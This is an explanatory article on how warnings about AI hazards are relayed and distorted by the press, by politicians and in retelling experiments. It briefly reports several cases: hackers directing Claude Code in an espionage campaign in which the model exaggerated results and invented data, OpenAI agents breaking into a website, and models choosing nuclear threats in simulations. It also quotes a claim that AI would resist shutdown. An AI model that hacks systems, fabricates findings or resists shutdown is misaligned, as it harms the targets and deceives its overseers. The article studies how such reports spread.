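# How Warnings About AI Hazards Reach the Public and Policymakers

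## How a risk message travels from source to audience

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) usually start with a few people who have seen a hazard firsthand, such as engineers at a company that builds AI models, academics who test them, or officials at a government institute. Most of the public and most legislators hear about it later from someone else. Researchers have studied how such warnings are relayed since the 1980s, at first for nuclear and chemical hazards. Many of them use the social amplification of risk framework (SARF), which describes how people and institutions strengthen or weaken the response to a hazard as they pass on messages about it.

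One example began on November 13, 2025, when the AI developer Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

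Three days later, the news site Axios published *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), which credited Anthropic with finding "what it says is the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack". Anthropic had written "largely executed without human intervention", which is a weaker claim. The 80 to 90 percent figure appears further down the story, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch. The story also quoted a post by Senator Chris Murphy: "This is going to destroy us — sooner than we think". The radio station WJBC dates the post to the Thursday, the day of Anthropic's announcement, so Murphy did not get the idea from Axios.

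On December 2 two other senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the National Cyber Director, the White House official for cybersecurity. They worked from Anthropic's report, not from the press, and quoted the word "largely" correctly. But they wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent "of the operation", although Anthropic's headline figure covered only tactical work, and they mentioned neither the human approvals nor the made-up data. Nearly every factual sentence in the letter has a footnote to the report, but a reader would still think the hackers did less than they did. A congressional hearing discussed the operation in depth on December 17, according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*.

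### The framework of 1988

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes provoke strong public concern and heavy economic losses. Risk analysts usually defined a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counted the same as one certain death. Most people judge risks differently, because they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. The paper's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radiation would probably kill nobody, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and more opposition for the whole industry.

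The 1988 explanation has two stages. People first pass on information about the hazard, and society then responds to it. Kasperson and colleagues called everyone who handles the message an "amplification station". This includes the scientist who made the assessment, public agencies, newspapers, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and co-workers, and even the final recipient.

A station first filters the signals that reach it, keeping only a fraction. It decodes these, then simplifies them, using mental shortcuts to draw conclusions. It adds value judgements about what someone ought to do, and may check the result against the views of its own social group. Then it composes a new message based on its own rules and role and on what it expects the next audience to want. A station can therefore change a message both when it receives it and when it passes it on.

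Four properties of the information affect how strongly people react:

- Volume. A large flow of stories can raise concern even when the stories are accurate and balanced, because reassurance does not reliably cancel out fear.
- Dispute. When experts argue in public, people tend to conclude that nobody understands the hazard.
- Drama. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days increased fears around the world.
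- Symbols. For nuclear energy the symbol was the mushroom cloud. For AI it is often a film: in Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament, Lord Fairfax of Cameron cites *Ex Machina* in arguing that AI systems would not let humans pull the plug.

In the second stage, people ask what the news suggests about future risk. A train wreck that kills many may cause little wider disturbance, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause much more if people take it as a sign that the operators do not understand or control the technology. Kasperson and colleagues called this "signal value". One of their examples was an official who resigns "in conscience", which the public may read as evidence that managers are hiding a risk. Political groups also take up the issue and harden their positions, and a place or technology can become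 stigmatized, so people avoid it.

The responses then have consequences of their own, which spread outward. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent. These consequences can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are the riskiest phases of operation.

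The public's response depends partly on the hazard itself. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an early study of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially shaped the size of the social and economic impacts, but amplification also varied systematically with the hazards' characteristics.

### Attenuation

Attenuation is a fall in attention, concern or response as a message travels, even if the hazard itself does not shrink. The examples from 1988 are indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses), smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are carcinogens found in peanut butter. Experts rated these as significant hazards, but the public took little interest. Some attenuation is necessary because people could not function if they attended to every risk they face, but it does harm when it delays protection that people need.

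Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, give the American opioid crisis as a case of attenuation. Warning signals grew stronger in the years before 2011, but the public response stayed muted, and the crisis grew into a national emergency. They also concede that most research on the framework has dealt with amplification, although attenuation is as common. One likely reason is that researchers can collect published newspaper stories but have much more trouble documenting a lack of coverage.

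A risk message can lose force because its source withholds it or because its audience is away. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had known for weeks that its AI agents had broken into a German website in May, and had not disclosed the incident. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relayed the report and added that the Senate was in recess until September 14, so part of the message's most important audience was away when the news came out.

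### Three things "amplified" can mean

People say that the media "amplified" a warning and may mean any of three things.

As a risk message travels, it can draw more attention, in the form of more stories, posts and hearings, which anyone with a news archive can count. It can also raise concern, meaning that people worry more or want more done. Establishing this takes a survey or an experiment, not a count of articles, and Kasperson and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how it changes people's minds. Finally, the message can be distorted, so that it asserts something the original did not. Researchers can detect distortion by comparing the texts or, as some experimenters have done, by watching people retell a message along a chain.

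The factual content of a risk message and the concern attached to it do not always change together. Senator Murphy's post expressed a great deal of concern but made no claim about how the attack had worked. The Axios phrase "fully automated" changed the content, but whether it made any reader more worried is unknown.

When a warning changes on its way to the public, it is sometimes hard to tell who changed it. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play out 21 simulated nuclear crises. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the headline figure to signalling, meaning threats, and says the models crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use less often. A few paragraphs later, it quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of the games "saw tactical nuclear use". Tom's Guide's *We're doomed*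 reported that the models launched nuclear weapons in 95 percent of scenarios. Someone who had read only the release's headline would think Tom's Guide had distorted the finding, but its claim is consistent with Payne's quotation. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) included Payne's caveat that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", though its headline gives little hint of it.

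### Who is speaking

Audiences judge a message partly by who sends it. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that a message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates may pass easily through the filters of journalists and readers, while a press release from the nuclear industry starts at a disadvantage because readers doubt that the industry is impartial.

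The profit motive that makes an industry less credible should make it more credible when it says something against its own interests. A company has a reason to call its product safe whether or not it is. Profit doesn't explain why a company would call its product dangerous, so it is more likely to be saying so because it is true.

Suppose a company that loses money by warning would issue a warning in 40 of 100 cases where the hazard is real and in 2 of 100 where it is not. Hearing the warning should raise a listener's odds that the hazard is real by a factor of 20. Now suppose that warnings also benefit the company somewhat, so that it would issue one in 20 of 100 cases with no hazard instead of 2. The warning should then raise the odds by a factor of only 2.

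When the House of Lords debated advanced AI on January 8, 2026, some members gave AI developers' worry as a reason for their own. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried", said Baroness Cass, according to Hansard. Lord Goldsmith argued that nobody could dismiss the signatories of public warnings as Luddites, since they were the architects of the technology. Several intermediaries also contributed to the debate. Lord Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie quoted an Anthropic scientist's words from the Guardian. The speeches do not establish that the developers' worry persuaded the peers, and Baroness Bennett began from scepticism about the hype.

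Others deny that such warnings go against the speaker's interests. After the cyberattack report of 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who called Anthropic's approach a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. In September 2026, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* reported that Republicans in Congress saw the warnings as a money grab. Whether a warning counts as "against interest" therefore depends partly on what the listener thinks the speaker's interests are, and listeners disagree about that even before anyone measures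 their trust in AI companies.

### Amplified compared with what?

Critics raised the main objection to SARF in the year it appeared. Saying that society has amplified a risk seems to assume a true level of risk that the response exceeds. Rayner (1988), in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*, and the sociologist Arie Rip both pressed the framework's founders on this. *It was like the Titanic*, an essay from Scotland's James Hutton Institute, gives the clearest version of the objection. A researcher can count how often the word "Zika" appears on Twitter during an outbreak, but the framework provides no way to decide how many mentions are too many. Attenuation has the same problem, since there is no agreed midpoint for a response to fall below. The essay also calls the word "amplified" ambiguous, because it could mean that a risk has become louder or that it has become riskier. If amplification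 makes a risk riskier through its ripple effects, neglect can do so too, as it did before the Grenfell Tower fire in London.

Kasperson and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in 1988 by writing that there is no such thing as "true" risk on one side and socially "distorted" risk on the other. But their puzzle only exists if some risks really are minor "as assessed by technical experts", so they still rely on expert judgement as the standard. In 2022 they replied that SARF "is a conceptual framework and not a theory", useful for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. This is a fair answer to the complaint that SARF cannot predict anything, but it does not supply the missing standard. The opioid researchers they cite found that they could not use the framework to determine whether society's response had been appropriate.

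Another reply is to give up the standard against which amplification is measured. Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, argue that where the science is uncertain or disputed, often the most one can say is that different groups think the others are exaggerating or understating the risk. Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, treat amplification as something people accuse one another of. Their interviewees, discussing outbreaks of animal-borne disease, talked of "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering" without drawing on the social amplification framework.

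The objection matters little for radon or smoking, because experts broadly agree and their estimate can stand in for the truth. It matters much more for AI, where views differ widely. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told a House roundtable in April 2026, "I don't think it's going to kill us". A newspaper that reports a 5 percent chance therefore amplifies the risk in Atkinson's view but attenuates it in Hubinger's.

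Many of the warnings come from the companies that build the systems and hold most of the evidence. Kasperson and colleagues noticed in 1988 that filtering can start during the risk assessment. Under public pressure over food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency had concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians never heard about exposure through the air, so they could not pass the information on. An AI developer could be similarly selective with its own test results. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, one security consultant complained that Anthropic had not published a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace that would let defenders look for the same attackers. Ten members of the House wrote in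 September 2026 that they could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

A good deal remains open to study without a true level of risk. Coverage can go up or down, worry can rise or fall in polls, and a headline either matches the report or doesn't. Only the verdict that a response was too much or too little needs the yardstick. For any particular warning, then, these are the things to find out:

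- Who spoke first, what had they seen for themselves, and what did they stand to gain or lose by speaking?
- Who relayed the warning, and in what order? Dates matter here, because a politician whom a newspaper quotes may have spoken before the newspaper did.
- What changed on the way: the attention, the concern or the content? For content, which version of the original is the right one to compare with?
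- Who responded, and did they write a letter, hold a hearing, pass a law, sell shares or do nothing?

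## What changes when people retell a risk message: chain experiments

It is often hard to tell who changed a real warning as it spread. Experimenters avoid this problem with a diffusion chain, a controlled version of the children's game of telephone. One person reads some material about a risk and tells a second, who has not seen the material and tells a third, and so on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method more than 90 years ago with British participants, who gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture.

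The researchers keep every version, so they can find the step where a change happened. They can also compare the tenth version with the first without settling how dangerous the hazard is.

### Ten conversations about triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, were the first to run a chain experiment with information about a risk. They chose triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent that their participants knew nothing about. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person had 18 minutes to read six articles from the first page of Google's results. The experimenters then shut down the computer and brought in the second person, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third.

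The messages shrank quickly. In the chain that the researchers describe in most detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only 13 of them came up in the next conversation and 3 in the last, all 3 in distorted form. People also added 7 new pieces, 2 of which lasted to the end. The chains ended up on different subjects, such as breast-feeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another. On average, 53 percent of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first position, and 87 percent was missing at the tenth.

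On average, speakers dropped reassuring statements faster than alarming ones, so the negative share of the message grew. Most participants made the message more alarming, but some made it more reassuring. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to shift the message further towards harm, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

Listeners mostly moved towards the tone of what they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

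new judgement = old judgement + *s* × (tone of the message − old judgement)

Judgements run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). Tone is the number of negative statements divided by the total number of positive and negative statements. The influence factor *s* is 0 if the listener ignores the message and 1 if the listener adopts its tone completely. The estimated *s* was 0.45, so listeners moved a little under halfway from their old judgement toward the message's tone. One weakness is that the participants had no prior opinion of triclosan, so the "old judgement" is their view of chemicals in food and cosmetics.

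The researchers then simulated chains in which each person also shifts the message towards their own view before passing it on. Even a neutral message soon becomes alarming if everyone starts out worried, and it becomes reassuring if everyone starts out unworried, so the same mechanism can produce either amplification or attenuation.

### Illustration: how a small bias adds up

The balance between harms and benefits can shift even if nobody invents anything. Suppose a report contains 100 statements of harm and 100 of benefit, and each person who retells it keeps 80 percent of the harms but only 60 percent of the benefits. These rates are made up for illustration.

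| Retellings | Harms left | Benefits left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 51 | 22 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 41 | 13 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 33 | 8 | 4.2 to 1 |

The ratio after the fifth retelling is (0.8 ÷ 0.6)⁵, or about 4.2. Someone who hears only that version would think the report was mostly about harm, although no single person was very selective.

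The drift in the triclosan chains was slower. In the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their counts, the ratio of negative to positive statements grew about 1.8-fold over five retellings. Most of that growth came in the first few retellings. The first raised the ratio by about 30 percent, much as in the table, but the fifth raised it by only about 6 percent.

### Nuclear power and food additives

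When researchers later coded the triclosan articles for another experiment, they classed 36 percent of the statements as negative and only 9 percent as positive. In *Bad News Has Wings*, by contrast, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had the first person in each chain read four documents with 21 positive and 21 negative statements.

Seven of the chains were about nuclear power, a "dread risk", meaning one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary and possibly catastrophic. The other seven were about food additives, which people dread less. Each chain had eight positions, and participants wrote messages to one another online.

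Jagiello and Hills tracked individual statements rather than word counts. Each time the message was retold, a statement about nuclear power had a 37 percent chance of being dropped and a 43 percent chance of being distorted. The figures for food additives were 35 and 46 percent, so dread did not appear to make people less accurate.

Across all positions in the chains, 74 percent of statements about nuclear power, the more dreaded topic, were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. The negative share rose reliably along the nuclear chains but not along the food-additive chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dreaded topics become negative faster, but their direct test found no significant difference in how the two topics changed along the chain (p = 0.622). It is safer to conclude only that the nuclear messages were more negative overall.

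Participants' sense of danger rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the topics. It rose more in people who had received a more negative message, and less in people who already knew more about the subject. In the nuclear chains, however, better-informed participants did not write reliably less negative messages, so an expert may stay fairly calm and still pass on an alarming account.

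### Does seeing the original repair the message?

Jagiello and Hills split every chain into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message. In the other, a different person saw that message and the four original documents. Both branches then continued to the eighth position.

Seeing the documents cut the distortion rate at the sixth position in the chain from 61 percent to 20 percent. People who saw them also added more statements that were not in the message they had received, presumably to restore facts that others had dropped.

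The documents had a much less clear effect on tone. In the nuclear chains, the sixth person was more negative than the first, with or without the documents, and the difference between the two branches was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). In the food chains, the tone had not reliably shifted by then, so the documents had no clear shift to reverse. Jagiello and Hills suggest that people who had just read a peer's negative message looked through the documents for facts that confirmed it.

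The paper's abstract calls re-exposure to the original information "ineffectual in reducing bias". The University of Warwick went further in its press release, telling journalists that the information had "virtually no effect" on people's increasingly negative outlook. The data do not support a claim that strong. The nuclear comparison had only seven people on each branch, too few to rule out a moderate improvement. It also measured what people wrote, whereas "outlook" suggests what they believed.

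In a larger project, Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim ran ten experiments with 11,000 participants, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*. As people retold news stories, they replaced facts with opinions and became more negative, especially if they thought they knew more than their audience. *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (Grigorian and Ngoh, 2022) reports that access to the original story reduced this tendency but did not prevent it. When the good news in a story was more surprising than the bad, however, people tended to emphasise the good.

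Someone who reads an AI developer's report after seeing alarming headlines is much like the sixth person who was given the documents. On this evidence, they would get more of the facts right but might well keep the slant of the headlines. Reading the report first could work better, since the people at the start of the nuclear chains, who had read only the documents, wrote more balanced messages than the sixth person on either branch.

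### Acute stress

People often hear about risks when they are already under pressure. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) tested how stress affects a single link of a chain. About half of the 141 people analysed first gave a job-application speech and did mental arithmetic in front of two interviewers in white coats, while the rest did a quiet version of the tasks with nobody watching. They all then read the same six triclosan articles and wrote a message about triclosan for another participant.

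The stressed group reacted less to the articles. Their concern rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 points in the control group. By the formula above, the stressed group moved 23 percent of the way towards the tone of the articles and the control group moved 43 percent, which is close to the earlier estimate.

The stressed group's messages were about as long as the control group's (219 words compared with 208) but less alarming, with 37 percent negative statements compared with 43 percent. The coders rated tone and did not check accuracy.

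The articles had four negative statements for every positive one, compared with about 3.3 in the control group's messages and about 2.6 in the stressed group's, so neither group tilted the balance further toward harm. Writers mainly cut neutral material, so a first retelling can be more opinionated than its source without being more one-sided, at least if the source is already very negative.

Participants who *felt* more stressed when asked about triclosan were also more concerned about it, and those who arrived feeling stressed wrote more negative messages, so stress does not simply calm people down. The smaller rise in concern was linked to the hormone cortisol, which stayed high after the feeling of stress had passed. The speech and arithmetic also had nothing to do with triclosan. Popovic and colleagues think people might pay more attention to bad news if the risk itself frightens them,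 as with news of an epidemic.

### From the laboratory to the newsroom

None of these chains was about AI. Nuclear power is probably the closest comparison, because some warnings about AI also describe an uncontrollable catastrophe, but nobody has shown that people retell warnings about the two in the same way. The participants in the nuclear and stress experiments were mostly in their early twenties, and none risked a complaint for getting a fact wrong.

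Journalists have documents in front of them and can phone the source. They also have editors who check their work and a duty to publish corrections. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) tested one of these advantages by letting people keep the text in view as they wrote. Online workers shortened 16 medical abstracts in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64, each working from the previous person's summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the originals.

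At the same length, the chains got the study's conclusion right about 25 percentage points less often. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain, the final summary contradicted the study's conclusion. Having a document to work from offers limited protection if the document is already someone else's summary, as it often is when a reporter rewrites another outlet's story.

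A good intermediary could help preserve the facts. People who worked from the best summary of the previous round preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as people who worked from the original, probably because the summary was easier to understand. However, they preserved the study's conclusion less well. The experiment did not test editors or corrections, so it may make professional reporting look worse than it is.

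Social media differs from a chain because users can pass on a post without rewriting it. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) asked some people to retell short stories and others only to say whether they would share the same stories. A threatening detail helped a story when people retold it, but did not make people significantly more willing to share it. Negative stories had an advantage in both cases.

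Most people also hear about a risk from more than one source. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a paper on experimental methods, describes a study in which people who learned from two others, once each, passed information on better than people who learned twice from the same person. Experiments with a single chain of retellers may therefore overstate how much information is lost when the public has several newspapers.

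The reteller may now be an AI model. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news story through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated this 100 times. About 9 of the story's 26 tracked details remained at the end. The city's name always survived, while hedges typically disappeared within a step or so. In other tests, the model toned down emotional texts and shifted both very cautious and very confident ones towards the same moderate certainty. Human readers found the model's versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. An AI summary of a warning might therefore sound calmer than the original and still leave out its caveats.

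## What the press and social media pass on about AI risk

People in the chain experiments had a single message to pass on, but newspapers and social media users also choose which risks to mention. Four large studies examine those choices for AI, covering Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018, Korean news and readers' comments from 2023 to mid-2024, and English-language news from 2022 to 2024 (two studies with overlapping samples). Twitter posts about AI risk were mostly about human extinction, while the later English-language news about AI risk mostly covered harms such as lost jobs, fraud, bias and loss of privacy. It is much harder to establish how much of this the public came to believe.

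### Experts came before accidents

Two researchers in Brazil applied the social amplification framework to a decade of Twitter posts to find when users began to connect AI with risk. They found that users mostly connected AI with existential risk, meaning events that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth, and that this idea became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014.

The researchers concluded that the amplification of AI risk started with experts speaking in public, whereas studies of amplification often start with an accident, such as the one at Three Mile Island. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history", according to a University of Nottingham blog. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*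 the same year, and in December Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind.

These statements came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which of them Twitter users were reacting to. The researchers acknowledged that tracing the spread would require further analysis of the user network. They did point to ripple effects, including new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative, all of which came about without a disaster to prompt them.

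Wall Street Journal coverage has a roughly similar turning point. AI-related risks made up a small share of the newspaper's articles before 2016 and have been prominent since, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). That share covers many kinds of risk, so it doesn't show whether the newspaper followed the discussion on Twitter.

All this describes a period before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Experts' statements, such as the open letters of 2023, still drew attention afterwards, but by then people could also judge AI from products they had used themselves.

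### Korean articles and the comments under them

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used the same framework to ask whether the Korean press and public saw the same risks. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI from 115 outlets, published on the web portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. Portals matter in Korea because 69 percent of people there reach news through search engines and aggregators, compared with an average of 33 percent across 46 countries. Kim and Jung also collected 68,393 comments by taking up to ten from each article, choosing those with the most likes minus dislikes.

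Kim and Jung sorted the texts with topic modelling, which finds groups of similar texts without a preset list of topics. A language model called BERT turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then groups texts whose numbers are close together and picks out the words typical of each group, which the researchers read to name the group. They split the articles into 1.78 million sentences, because one article can cover several topics, but kept each comment whole. They dropped comments of three words or fewer, which left 46,662 comments.

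The six largest topics in the articles were business adoption of AI, robots, new products such as Microsoft's Copilot, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits, and stock investment. None of these is a risk, though together they account for only 12 percent of the sentences. The comments were more negative. Their largest topic was short selling (betting that a share price will fall), and others included game regulation and cryptocurrency losses.

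The topic names hide some of what people were discussing. Typical words for "game regulation" include "drawing", "web comics" and "copyright", and one of its comments is about comic authors' fears for their work. A comment comparing ChatGPT to the film *Terminator* ended up under "cryptocurrencies and damages".

To compare risks directly, Kim and Jung took the definitions of 22 risks from an earlier analysis of government guidelines and measured how close each one was to each topic:

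similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

*A* is the list of numbers for the risk and *B* is the list for the topic. The top of the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom cancels out the lists' overall size. A result of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Kim and Jung treat 0.5 or more as meaningful. The table gives the scores of the five closest matches for the articles and for the comments. It also shows the top five risks in the Korean government's guidelines, ranked by emphasis. A dash means a risk was outside the top five.

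| Risk | Score in comments | Score in articles | Government rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.507 | 0.558 | – |
| Industry disruption | 0.506 | 0.518 | – |
| Governance | 0.492 | 0.510 | – |
| Job losses | 0.483 | – | – |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 0.482 | – | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | – | 0.576 | – |
| Hallucination (made-up output) | – | 0.508 | 2 |
| Privacy | – | – | 3 |
| Intellectual property | – | – | 4 |
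| Bias | – | – | 5 |

Kim and Jung conclude that the public amplified misuse and job losses, while the press stressed cybersecurity and industry disruption. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Misuse is the risk that the comments match most closely, but the articles match it even more closely. Three of the five risks are on the lists for both comments and articles, and job losses fall below the researchers' own threshold. The measure also captures only the subject of a text, so an article arguing that fears of hacking are overblown could match "cybersecurity" as closely as one warning about hacking.

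Kim and Jung also conclude that the press had limited influence, because topics that were prominent in the articles were often not prominent in the comments. This is suggestive, since commenters had probably at least seen the headline, and many still wrote about something else. But they did not test whether the comments changed after the coverage did, and the mismatch in topics could arise even if the articles had changed many readers' minds.

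### Which harms the press reports

Korean articles about generative AI were mostly about business. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied which harms journalists choose when they do write about harm, in two analyses of online news from January 2022 to October 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles from six countries and uses a different list of risks. For both, the team found articles through GDELT, a database of world news, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise each harm and assign it to a category. The two samples overlap in countries and dates, so one does not independently confirm the other.

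In the 27-country sample, 51 percent of the articles reported societal harms. These were mainly economic damage, such as lost jobs, and deception, such as fake election news. Legal and rights-related harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 33 percent. Cognitive harms, such as relying too much on AI or losing human creativity, appeared in 14 percent, and unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes, in 8 percent. Existential risk appeared in 7 percent and environmental harm in 2 percent.

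The figure for existential risk may be slightly too high. When the team checked GPT-4o's labels against those of human coders, the model had caught 95 percent of the existential harms, but a quarter of the harms it labelled existential belonged in other categories. Even this accuracy is surprising, because the instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error.

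The six-country study used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that reported risks in each category. One article can report risks in several categories.

| Type of risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
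| Malicious use | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| *Number of articles* | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

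South African and Israeli outlets wrote more about discrimination, which Allaham and colleagues suggest could be explained by the history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East. But the Daily Maverick supplied 72 percent of the South African articles and the Jerusalem Post supplied 71 percent of the Israeli ones, so the difference may simply reflect what those two newsrooms chose to cover.

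### The same category, opposite fears

The team also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets reported discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles, compared with 25 percent for left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets also wrote more about malicious use (43 percent versus 36) and less about socioeconomic and environmental harm (26 percent versus 37).

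Right-wing and left-wing American outlets covered different kinds of AI bias, so these numbers don't show that the right worries more about discrimination against minorities. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition software had wrongly flagged as a carjacking suspect. On malicious use, the right feared that a government would use AI to silence conservatives, while the left feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

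More than half of the right-wing articles came from just two sites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so one would expect it to publish complaints about biased chatbots. The ratings put Fox Business and Forbes in a separate right-centre group, which reported socioeconomic and environmental harm more often than any other group.

Right-wing outlets mentioned extinction somewhat more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent across the 27-country sample. The figure for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand was 23.1 percent, but 3 articles out of 13 would give that percentage, and Allaham and colleagues note that the region had very few right-wing articles.

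### Risks that receive little coverage

In the six-country study, the press covered human-computer interaction least of any risk category, at 9 percent overall. This category includes people relying too heavily on AI, becoming emotionally dependent on it and handing over decisions they should make themselves. Compared with the experts' lists, press coverage may attenuate these risks.

The raw percentages exaggerate such gaps, however. Malicious use appears in 71 percent of the expert documents in the MIT repository but in only 33 percent of the news articles. The experts were trying to list every risk, whereas a journalist usually reports on one event, so the lower figure does not mean that the press plays malicious use down. Rankings give a fairer comparison. Malicious use ranks third among the experts and second in the press. Misinformation ranks last of the seven among the experts but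 fifth in the press, only seven articles behind AI safety and failures.

The press also covered risks that official documents had omitted. In a sample of harms from the 27 countries, the human coders found 16 kinds of risk missing from a list based on eight government and 16 company policies. These included over-reliance, harm to mental health, environmental damage and existential risk. Whether the press or the experts have omitted a risk therefore depends on which experts the press is compared with.

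How risks rank also depends on how researchers draw the categories. In the six-country study, environmental harm belongs to the most reported category because the repository groups it with jobs and inequality. In the 27-country study, it has its own category and comes last. The team left some risks, including technical failures and the concentration of power, out of the 27-country ranking because GPT-4o was too unreliable at recognising them, so their absence doesn't show how often journalists wrote about them.

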